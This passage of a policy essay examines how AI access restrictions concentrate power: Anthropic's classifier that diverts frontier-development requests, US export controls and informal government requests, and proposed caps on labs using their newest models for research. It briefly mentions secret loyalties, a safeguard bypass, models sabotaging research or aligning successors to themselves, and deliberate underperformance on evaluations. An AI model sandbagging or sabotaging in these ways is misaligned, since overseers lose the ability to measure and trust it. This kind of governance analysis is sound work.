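The hidden version matters for the concentration of power even though it lasted only days. It resembled, on a small scale, the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues worry about, because the model appeared to work for its user while following other instructions from its maker. Anthropic did disclose the policy, and hindering a competitor's training code is very far from a coup. But users learned of the policy from the system card, not from the model's answers, and a company that wanted to keep such a policy secret could have left it out of the card.

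### The restriction in late 2026

Fable 5.2 still has the safeguard. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the blocked tasks as a "narrow set". The examples are now training infrastructure, chip design and the development of kernels (the low-level programs that do a chip's calculations) for certain non-standard chips. Pretraining systems are no longer among the examples, but the list is not exhaustive, so Anthropic may still block work on them.

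| Type of request | What happens on Fable 5.2 | Verification programme that can lift the block |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Cyber Verification Program |
| Much dual-use biology | Falls back to Opus 5 | Life Sciences Verification Program |
| Frontier model development | Falls back to Opus 5 | None listed |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked with no fallback | None listed |

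As the last column shows, biologists and security professionals can get fuller access by showing that their work is legitimate. In its September system card, Anthropic described verification programmes for those two fields only. A rival developer with excellent safeguards has no comparable way to qualify.

Anthropic's descriptions of the restriction also vary. The June system card gives a safety reason, but it also has a section titled "Welfare concerns with the initial version of our competitive use safeguards". *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, explains the category as requests that could help build "competing AI models", which the company's commercial terms restrict, and doesn't mention other developers' safeguards. A customer who read only the guide would take the restriction for a rule against competitors, though a short technical guide may leave out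 the longer explanation, and a restriction can serve both safety and commercial purposes.

It is unclear whether OpenAI or Google has an equivalent. Lambert wrote in June that safety measures had never before changed access to modern language models in this way, which suggests that Anthropic was the first to do it openly. A rival could have added a similar classifier since then or had a hidden one all along.

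### Who falls behind

Anthropic's figure of 0.03% of traffic is a poor measure of the effect on competition. Very few organisations train frontier models, so a restriction aimed only at them would affect almost none of Anthropic's traffic, even if it hurt them badly.

How much a restriction hurts outsiders depends on what they can use instead. Blocked users of Fable 5 got Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's best generally available model until that morning, so the restriction set them back by only one model. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Goldman that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 or other companies' frontier models. In June, that was a real advantage for anyone who could use Fable 5 without limits.

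By November, OpenAI's and Google's best models ranked just behind Anthropic's, so being unable to use Fable to train their next models probably makes little difference to them. The restriction matters more to a start-up, a university group or an open-model developer that has no comparable model of its own. These groups can still rent a model from OpenAI or Google if those companies allow the work, so a restriction by one company mostly sends customers to its competitors. If all the leading developers imposed the same restriction, everyone else would have to build frontier models with tools older or weaker than theirs.

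The restriction would then protect the leading group from newcomers more than it would help Anthropic against OpenAI. Lambert called the hidden safeguard a market-entrenchment tactic, whereas he found the biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but consistent. That distinction seems right, because a block on hacking keeps a dangerous capability from people who might misuse it, while a block on building AI denies outsiders the means to catch up, which the company imposing it still uses every day.

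Trusted access carries a different risk, because the developer chooses which defenders get it. Giving defenders a head start can reduce the power of attackers, as Glasswing did, but the first defenders Anthropic named were mostly very large companies. A small software firm outside the programme had to wait while its bigger competitors secured their products. Anthropic has since expanded access considerably, and letting defenders apply for verification is fairer than relying on invitations, but the company still sets the criteria.

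Anthropic also sees more of its customers' work. With Fable 5, it began requiring that all traffic on Mythos-class models be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. Anthropic says it needs the data to detect complex attacks and reduce mistaken blocks. It also says that it won't train models on the data and that it logs every time a person looks at it. Those protections are sensible, but a business that depends on the best model has to trust Anthropic to honor them.

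### The case for withholding help from rivals

The best argument for the restriction, like the argument against it, rests on the fact that a model can speed up AI research. If it does, selling it without limits speeds up every rival at once, including those that take the fewest precautions. They all reach dangerous capabilities sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control such systems. Having competitors close behind also gives the leader a reason to shorten its safety tests, whereas a company with a comfortable lead can delay a release with less risk of being overtaken.

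In the earlier example, the follower needs 8 months to reach the leader's present level using its own model, but would need only 6 using the leader's. The ban therefore adds two months in which only one company has that capability, but it also lets the lead keep growing instead of holding steady. Two months could be valuable if the capability is something like designing a dangerous virus and if researchers use the time to build defences.

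But the frontier moves by 20 points a year with or without the restriction. The restriction slows the companies behind Anthropic but doesn't directly slow Anthropic, so it can't do much about the "overall pace of AI development" while Anthropic is in front. It might help indirectly if a more secure lead made Anthropic hurry less. But the safeguard doesn't commit Anthropic to using the extra time that way, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it did.

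The first version of the system card justified the safeguard partly by "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Anthropic removed those words from the explanation when it revised the card on June 11. The card also reported no sustained, AI-driven doubling in the pace of Anthropic's progress. A model can be useful to a rival without doubling anyone's speed, but a smaller speed-up weakens the arguments on both sides of the dispute, because the restriction then gains less time for safety and adds less to Anthropic's lead.

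A defender of the restrictions can also argue that a partial release spreads capability further than no release. If Anthropic had been unwilling to release Fable 5 without a limit on frontier development, the public would have had to wait for a model that was useful for almost everything else. The argument holds for the cybersecurity and biology blocks, because Anthropic said it had made them broad in order to release the model quickly. It is weaker for the frontier-development classifier. The revised system card lists that classifier among the safeguards that let Anthropic release the model safely, but Anthropic was unsure how serious the risk was.

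The restriction also fits its stated purpose poorly. Anthropic is worried about developers with weaker safeguards, but the classifier is triggered by the task, whatever precautions the developer takes, so a careful rival gets the same fallback as a reckless one. Anthropic could instead open a verification programme for AI developers, as it has for biologists, and give full access to those whose safeguards match its own. But few of its competitors would want Anthropic to inspect them and decide which of them deserved its best model. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for Glasswing's cybersecurity work, and the case for such a body is stronger when the applicants are Anthropic's rivals.

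## Government control of access and research

If companies should not decide alone who gets the best models, the state is the obvious alternative. In 2026 the US government began making these decisions, usually for one model or company at a time and without new legislation.

Either kind of limit can give a government power. If officials decide who may use the best models, companies that want to sell them and customers that want to buy them have a reason to stay on good terms with those officials. Officials who decide who may do frontier research also learn what each company is working on and can hold back the ones they dislike. A government can exempt itself from both limits. If a president's agencies kept a model that everyone else had lost access to, the president would have the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about, without the government having developed the model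 itself.

The US government intervened in five main ways in 2026:

| Intervention | Who decided | Authority | Outside review | Who kept access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | The defense secretary | Supply-chain security law | Courts | Civilian customers |
| Executive order of June 2 | The president; the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold | The president's control of federal agencies | None built in | The government first, then partners it helps to choose |
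| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30 | The Commerce Department | Export law, read in a new way | A lawsuit, filed a week before the controls ended | At first no customers, then approved US organisations |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9 | Two White House offices | None, as it was a request | None | About 20 partners |
| Reported pause in cryptography research | The NSA | None known, as it was a request | None known | A small team working with the NSA |

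### A voluntary scheme with a secret threshold

According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), President Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the executive order on May 21 but delayed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

The version Trump signed, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can give the government such a model up to 30 days before other partners get it, and officials help to choose those partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licences, and nobody can sue to enforce it.

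The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how much machinery it creates. Developers may decline to take part, but those that do must accept a threshold they may never see. The NSA also has an interest in the result because it uses AI itself. In August, an official described that use to Defense One (2026), which reported that the agency was pushing to adopt the technology faster. The order provides for restrictions on how the government uses the models it receives, but leaves the agencies to write those restrictions.

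### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so it limited the company's research as well as its sales. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos too. Its red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, had been using the model through Project Glasswing, according to an official cited by Defense One.

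*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company, confidentially and without public consultation.

Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But Fable's users send questions and get answers without seeing the model's weights or code, and Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Commerce might reply that rivals can copy a model through distillation, but people can also reconstruct a program's source code from its compiled version, with difficulty,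 and the rules don't treat sharing the compiled version with a foreigner as an export. Commerce also justified a ban on nearly all foreigners with a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

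The two sides disagreed about the facts too. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports Sacks' claim that this made a cyber weapon usable and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed a few minor flaws. In its own tests, older and weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had offered only verbal evidence.

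If the danger was as serious as Sacks claimed, a fast and secret order was reasonable. But the public evidence favours Anthropic, because banning one model does little good if attackers can get the same help from several others, which the government reportedly had no plans to restrict.

The controls ended through bargaining. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls altogether. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless coding more often. The company promised officials earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside government testers, advance copies of its threat reports and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this extended work already under way, and much of it may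 be good for security. But although the executive order of June 2 had made cooperation voluntary, Anthropic made these promises while its best products were off the market.

The episode also shows that a measure can reduce a company's lead while increasing the state's power. In the two-company example, slowing only the leader was one way to stop the gap from growing. Commerce slowed Anthropic in a similar way with a letter, and decided on its own which company to slow and for how long.

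### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government, the Defense Department. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) traces the dispute to late February, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government rarely gives to American firms.

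Anthropic challenged the designation in court and was still fighting it there in mid-June, as Rozenshtein noted.

Critics feared that Anthropic could change its models against a customer's wishes. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the analyst Ben Thompson argues that the hidden safeguard on Fable 5 proved that Anthropic could and would silently alter a model to suit its own policies. An army has good reason to avoid a supplier like that, but it could buy from someone else, whereas the designation also labels the company a danger. When Commerce imposed the export controls, Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, which made it harder to believe that the government's decisions about Anthropic were independent of one another.

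### Requests instead of orders

OpenAI did not receive an order like Anthropic's, but in late June the White House's cyber and science offices asked it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said officials were worried because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

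About 20 partners got access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving them "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI's executives could not explain how the approvals worked, but said the company sent officials a list and got feedback. After the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the model, OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official denied that the government had cleared it, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

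OpenAI also described the arrangement as voluntary but objected to making it permanent. It had been discussing the release with officials since before the Fable ban, so fear of a similar ban can't fully explain why it agreed. Still, it had just seen what could happen to a company that disagreed with the government about a model's safety. A request made in those circumstances can have much the same effect as an order, but it leaves the company with no order to challenge in court.

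The request about cryptography went further because it concerned research itself. Over several months, OpenAI and Anthropic separately used unreleased models to find weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The New York Times reported in December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. One fear was that China might steal the work. The NSA responded to the reports on December 8 by denying that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

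The companies announced no pause in the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies don't plan to publish their methods.

Secrecy is easier to defend here than in the Fable case. Publishing a method for breaking encryption would help attackers before banks and governments could replace their systems, and the government did warn the public to start replacing them. But secrecy leaves a few people at two companies and a code-breaking agency with knowledge that could expose other people's messages. The agency can use that knowledge to protect the public or to spy, and outsiders can't easily tell which it is doing. The risk should shrink as people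 move to encryption unaffected by the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027.

VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes delays their release, in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei mostly approved, calling the handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking". If his report is right, companies need the government's permission more often than the White House admitted in July.

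### How much discretion a rule leaves

Discretion gives officials power even when they use it honestly, because companies will try to please them. How much discretion officials have depends on the form of the limit.

Under a uniform numerical rule, legislators exercise most of the discretion when they write the rule. Suppose the law forbids AI research with models less than nine months old, as the AI Futures Project has suggested. To enforce it, an official needs the date each model finished training and a record of the models that researchers used. The company can tell in advance whether it complies, and a judge can check. Officials still have to decide what counts as AI research, how to date a model that its developer keeps updating, and which violations to pursue. Legislators could also choose a number that in practice restricts only one company.

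When officials judge models case by case, they have new choices to make with each one. Before restricting Fable 5, officials had to decide how serious the bypass was, which other models to compare it with, how long the ban should last and who should get an exception. Commerce had no published standard for any of these decisions. Comparing Fable 5 with other models might well have changed the outcome.

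The NSA's threshold falls between the two. It may be a number, but a developer who can't see it can't tell whether the agency applies it equally or has changed it.

Judgement has advantages over a fixed numerical threshold, however. A threshold applies equally to careful and reckless companies, and it can fail to cover a small model with an unusually dangerous skill. It also goes out of date quickly when AI is improving fast, so someone must have the power to revise it.

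One compromise is to make officials explain their judgement in a standard form. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale of this kind for bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Officials could still give different scores, but to score the first item they would need to compare the model with its competitors, and a court could ask to see the comparison. The drawback is that large companies are writing the standard by which governments may later judge them and their smaller rivals.

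### Are governments more accountable than companies?

Supporters of government control can reply that somebody has to decide, and that voters can at least remove a government. Thompson opposes leaving the decision to a company. He argues that Anthropic's leaders think they should have the final say over how people use its AI, and by extension over AI generally. Their sincerity worries him more than cynicism would, because people who are sure of their good intentions can justify almost anything.

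This is a strong argument for giving the state final authority over serious dangers, and many of the Fable order's critics accept it. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, and Amodei called for one days before the ban, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), from the security group AI Village, likewise accepts that countries may regulate AI companies but asks for a more transparent process. Most of the disagreement was about how the government had acted.

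But an election is a weak check on decisions that voters never hear about. It also comes too late to help a company that loses its main product for three weeks. The reply holds only if the government is also accountable between elections.

The most helpful step would be for the government to publish which abilities make a model dangerous and what a developer must do to release a model. The government could still keep its test questions secret. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set such standards and a defined process if the government wants to switch models on and off.

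Courts act more slowly than officials do. The dispute over the supply-chain designation was still before the courts more than three months after Hegseth's ultimatum, and Commerce lifted the Fable controls only seven days after a company sued over them. Emergency orders could therefore be made to expire after a week or two unless a judge extended them, which would still let officials act immediately when they had to.

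The June order names many agencies, but dividing the work among them is only a limited check on power, because the others only advise the NSA's director on the threshold and nearly all of them answer to the same president. A more useful division would separate the people who test models from those who decide about them, and both from agencies that want to use the models. Congress would also need to hear about cases while they were still under way.

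Equal treatment is the best protection against favouritism. After the ban, Anthropic asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", and any company would find it harder to object to a restriction that covered every model with the same abilities. Although the government also restricted GPT-5.6, it allowed OpenAI a limited launch but imposed a ban on Anthropic, and it left GPT-5.5 unrestricted.

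None of these checks works well against informal requests, because judges and legislators can't review a request they don't know about. Requiring officials to record every request, tell a congressional committee about it at once and publish it after a delay would make it possible to apply the other checks.

### Why international limits centralise more

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though still fairly pessimistic about both. The US aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any or requiring that there be only one manufacturer. An AI regulator could similarly read each company's safety case, a detailed argument that the company's next step is safe, and keep the contents from competitors. The companies would keep competing, and the regulator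 would not control any powerful AI.

Carlsmith thinks this arrangement is much harder to copy between hostile countries. To approve an American project, international inspectors would need to see its technical secrets, and the United States would expect any inspector linked to China to pass them on. China would have the same fear about its own projects. A leak could also speed up secret projects that ignore the agreement.

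Countries could avoid this problem by sharing everything, perhaps in one joint project, or by letting one dominant power decide for the rest. Either would centralise AI development. They could instead stop all frontier work, but they would then have no agreed way to restart it.

The need to enforce a pause adds to the pressure for government control. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Inspectors can find large data centres, but finding everyone who is working on better algorithms would take a surveillance system that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary".

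Carlsmith still thinks restraint may be worth it, mainly because he takes seriously the chance that uncontrolled AI could kill or disempower everyone. But during a delay, people would die whom advanced AI might have saved, and other catastrophes would remain possible. By his rough estimate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that reduction for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

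Countries may also be less tempted to cheat than people assume. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country is safer rushing too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may not be worth that. Two countries that see the choice this way mainly need reassurance that the other will hold back, and providing it takes less power than forcing them to comply. Carlsmith acknowledges that the example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger.

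Unrestrained development can also concentrate power in whichever company or state wins. A slower pace would give countries time to build checks and balances. Even a government that doubted the extinction risk might join an agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. But Carlsmith is especially worried about plans in which one country or alliance, even a democratic one, uses AI-powered military dominance to enforce restraint.

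To limit abuse, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring transparency and adding sunset clauses, which end an agreement on a set date unless its members renew it. Rivals may find sunset clauses the easiest to accept, because they don't require trust in an inspector. But rivals would also know when the race could resume, which gives them a reason to prepare for that date in secret.

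## Barring a leading developer from its own best model

A research-use cap restricts the developer itself, unlike most of the limits described so far, which apply to people who want to use its models. The developer's researchers keep working, but with a weaker model than the best one they have. Three proposals from 2026 take this form, and they would have quite different effects on the leader's advantage.

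### Howard's rule, the nine-month cap and the waiting period

In a Twitter thread the day after Fable 5 came out, Howard proposed a rule that would bar the lab with the top-ranked model from using it for frontier AI work and give everyone else access. Howard opposes a slowdown and meant the rule as a challenge to people who want one. He argued that if they also own the best model, they should start by barring their own organisation from using it.

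The AI Futures Project proposes that every frontier company be allowed to use AI to conduct or assist AI research only if that AI finished training at least nine months earlier. In early December 2026, Anthropic would have had to use something like the first version of Mythos Preview, which staff received in February, while customers used Fable 5.2. In a more complicated version of the proposal, no model above a set ECI score could help with research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls the age version a lag and the score version a freeze. A lag moves forward with the frontier, whereas a freeze stays at the same score until somebody raises it, so a freeze becomes more restrictive every month.

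Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and that a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic released new versions of Fable in September and November, so a wait of that length would keep its researchers roughly one version behind. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement without banning the mundane jobs that AI companies have given their models for years, such as writing code to filter data. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait as an experiment.

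### Does the frontier stop?

Howard wrote that, "by definition", the frontier doesn't advance under the rule. This seems to assume that only the top lab can advance the frontier, and that it can't do so without its best model. But the leader gives up only that model and keeps its researchers, its chips and all its older models. A follower that overtakes the leader also advances the frontier.

In the two-company example, the follower catches up after two and a half years under this rule, and the frontier rises by 40 points in that time. The follower then finishes a slightly better model and becomes the top-ranked lab. It now has to stop using its own best model for research, while the old leader gets access to that model and starts catching up. If they keep swapping places, each spends about half its time gaining 16 points a year and half gaining 20, so both average 18. The frontier therefore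 rises by 16 points a year while there is a clear leader and by 18 once there isn't, compared with 20 without the rule.

A stricter rule, requiring the top lab to stop frontier research altogether, would come closer to what Howard claimed. The frontier would stand still, but only for the six months the follower needs to gain 10 points. After that, the two labs would take turns advancing it, and it would rise by about 10 points a year.

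Howard's rule is therefore much more certain to narrow the gap than to stop progress. That isn't much of a problem for Howard, who wants the technology spread widely and fast, but it is for the people the rule is supposed to satisfy. The slowdown at the frontier is fairly small, while the follower speeds up from 15 points a year to 20. A second company then reaches each dangerous capability sooner, which is the outcome Anthropic said it feared.

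### One company or all of them

The nine-month cap and the waiting period would apply to every frontier company, so they would slow the follower as well as the leader. Their effect on the lead depends on whose models the follower can use. elifland and romeo distinguish "internal-only" lags from "uniform" ones, which also cover use outside the company. Under an internal-only lag, a rival could use a new model for research from the day of its release, while the company that built it still had to wait.

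The table extends the earlier example to these cases, on the assumption that a model's usefulness for research declines steadily with age, so a wait of about ten weeks reduces speed by a quarter as much as a wait of nine months.

| Rule | What the follower uses | Leader's gain per year | Follower's gain per year | Change in gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Its own newest model | 20 | 15 | +5 |
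| Howard's rule | The leader's newest model | 16 | 20 | −4 |
| Nine-month cap on both | Its own older model | 16 | 13 | +3 |
| Nine-month cap on both | The leader's older model | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Ten-week wait for both | Its own older model | 19 | 14.5 | +4.5 |
| Ten-week wait for both, internal-only | The leader's newest model | 19 | 20 | −1 |

In this example, access matters more than the length of the wait. The gap narrows with a ten-week wait if access is open, but keeps growing under a nine-month cap without open access. Anthropic's policy in December 2026 imposed a 14-day wait on itself and blocked outsiders' frontier work, which in this example is very close to having no limit.

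Someone who cares only about rivalry between companies should therefore prefer Howard's rule, even though it puts the whole burden on one company. A cap on everyone is better for someone who mainly wants more time, because in the example it holds the frontier to 16 points a year without speeding up the follower.

### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project expects an age-based cap to have most of its effect late, when rapid progress leaves older models far behind. Compared with the compute floors the group also proposed, the cap would allow faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

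Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, projects that Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI's ability to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. If companies kept to Anthropic's 14 days throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

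Full automation of AI research arrives later by about the length of the wait. Later milestones are delayed more, because each late model also delays the next. Even those delays are short, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that the present proposal would not gain that much time.

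Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticized the 14 days more harshly. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, and changed the 50 to 85 after reading the new essay. Häggström supposes, optimistically, that dangerous capability is still six generations of Claude away once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would then add up to a delay of 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

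The two sets of projections agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The calculation for 60 to 90 days also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, so a real law would probably gain less time.

### Letting the public have each model first

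A nine-month cap would probably produce what the AI Futures Project calls a "negative internal-public gap", in which the public gets each model before the company uses it for its own research. Auditors could then find secret loyalties more easily, because they could rent a newer model than the one that helped build the system they were checking. The group adds that the cap would delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

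But a minimum age doesn't force a developer to release its model. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, and under the nine-month cap it could now use the model for research. A shorter wait would do even less. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a model of that class. If a 90-day wait had started the day staff got it, they could still have begun using it for research 15 days ahead of the public.

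Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes amending Amodei's wait so that a developer must make a model publicly available for at least 90 days before using it to help build its successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research, but concedes that this would not slow AI enough by itself.

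A good argument for both proposals is that if a model is too dangerous to sell, a company should not be using it, with fewer safeguards and almost no outside scrutiny, to design a stronger one. But the proposals would also give a company eager to start its next project a new reason to release a model before it was safe. "Public" also needs a careful definition. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but it hands frontier-development requests to an older model. Anthropic could therefore meet Patel's condition with a model that does frontier-development work for Anthropic's researchers but not for researchers elsewhere.

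### What counts as AI research

To enforce a research-use cap, someone has to judge whether a model's work is AI research. The AI Futures Project would give this job to auditors, such as embedded evaluators, and says this "seems doable with some iteration".

Anthropic already uses a classifier on Fable 5 to try to recognise frontier-model development in customers' requests, and it could run something similar on its own staff's traffic. That would be harder, because frontier development is much of an AI company's daily work, rather than a tiny part of it as with customers' requests, and is mixed in with ordinary engineering. For instance, a program that makes chips run more efficiently can cut the cost of both serving customers and training the next model. Staff who know how the classifier works could also split a project into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's staff already read only a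 tiny share of the records its monitors flag, so people could not check all of this by hand, and auditors would also have to rely on AI.

Anthropic's 14-day promise covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models, so an auditor would have to judge the researchers' purpose. That test is easy to get around because almost any project has more than one purpose. A California bill, SB 27, also covers results. It would bar a developer from using a new model's output to materially improve its frontier architectures or training processes, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing SB 27*. They like the definition but find it somewhat vague.

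annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, avoids most of the difficulty by banning all internal use of a new model during the wait, except for safety testing. An auditor would then mostly need to know whether the model had run, and for whom. This version also does more about power inside a company. Under Howard's rule, the nine-month cap or Amodei's wait, a chief executive could still use the newest model on its first day for political strategy or finding weaknesses in rivals' computers, because neither is AI research. The price is that staff could not use it for harmless work either.

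All of these rules need to address outsourcing. Howard would let everyone except the leader use the top model, including a start-up that the leader pays to do its research. Lifland and colleagues see the same gap in SB 27, since start-ups could use a large developer's newest model without waiting, and the results might reach that developer. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies under its compute floors agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. A research-use cap would need similar terms.

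### Exemptions for safety work

A company needs to run its newest model to test it, and most supporters of a cap would allow other uses too. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. These concerns are reasonable, because the group expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and a regulator will know less about any given project than the company does. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant.

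One of the group's solutions is to require companies to do a minimum amount of safety research and publish the results, and to ban AI-assisted safety research on the rest of their computers. A company that disguised capabilities work as safety work would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its rivals. But companies would keep their most sensitive code out of work they had to publish, so they would experiment on less realistic systems and learn less about the real ones.

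annawang's exemption is narrower. It covers safety testing of the waiting model, plus emergencies in which an auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident. If a harmful model were already causing damage and the developer had just trained a corrected one that could counter it, nobody would want the correction to sit on a shelf for 90 days.

### Hidden models, near-ties and moving dates

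Howard's rule requires ranking models, but public rankings leave out unreleased ones, which matter most. From METR's chart of the capabilities of Anthropic's internal and public models, Brinton calculated that the best model available to most of Anthropic's staff averaged about 5 points above the best public one from late February to late September 2026 on AECI, the chart's capability scale. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that staff at both companies were worried about their employers' unreleased models.

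If the ranking covered only public models, a company could give up its public model and keep using its stronger private one. If it covered private models as well, the other half of Howard's rule would require the company to give everyone access to a model it may consider too dangerous to release. Howard's thread doesn't address this problem. The most sensible fix is probably to bar the leader from using such a model for research and drop the requirement to share it, though the rule would then do less to help rivals catch up.

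Near-ties cause a different problem. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 on the ECI and found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. A difference too small to measure reliably would decide which company had to give up its best model. That company might not lose much, because Howard's rule takes away only the top-ranked model. Anthropic could stop using Fable 5.2 for research and rent GPT-6.2 Astra instead, if OpenAI would sell it for that purpose. OpenAI, in second place, could use both. A company would therefore be better off in second place, and might delay a release or make its model do badly on the tests to avoid ranking first. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often catch deliberate underperformance by training the model further on research tasks to see what it can do.

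The top company on Epoch AI's index has also changed often, after a median of about seven weeks, so companies might have to switch research models in the middle of a project. A regulator could treat every company within a few points of the top as a joint leader and bar each of them from using any of the group's best models. That would be more stable, but it would in effect cap the whole leading group and no longer help the company in second place.

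An age-based cap requires a date rather than a ranking, but the date can be hard to set because companies can keep changing an internal model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes systems that learn from the company's own code, gain new tools and split into several variants, with no clear line between versions. SB 27 would start the waiting period at the last change to the model's weights, so a company would have to keep a copy unchanged for the whole period before using it.

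annawang would make the date easier to prove. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, and the wait would start on the day of filing. Changing the weights would change the fingerprint, so nobody could pass off a newer model as an older one. Legislators might start with ten days and work up to 90. The developer could keep training during the wait. annawang decided against blocking that too, partly because developers would then save fewer intermediate versions for testing.

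### How far the law reaches internal use

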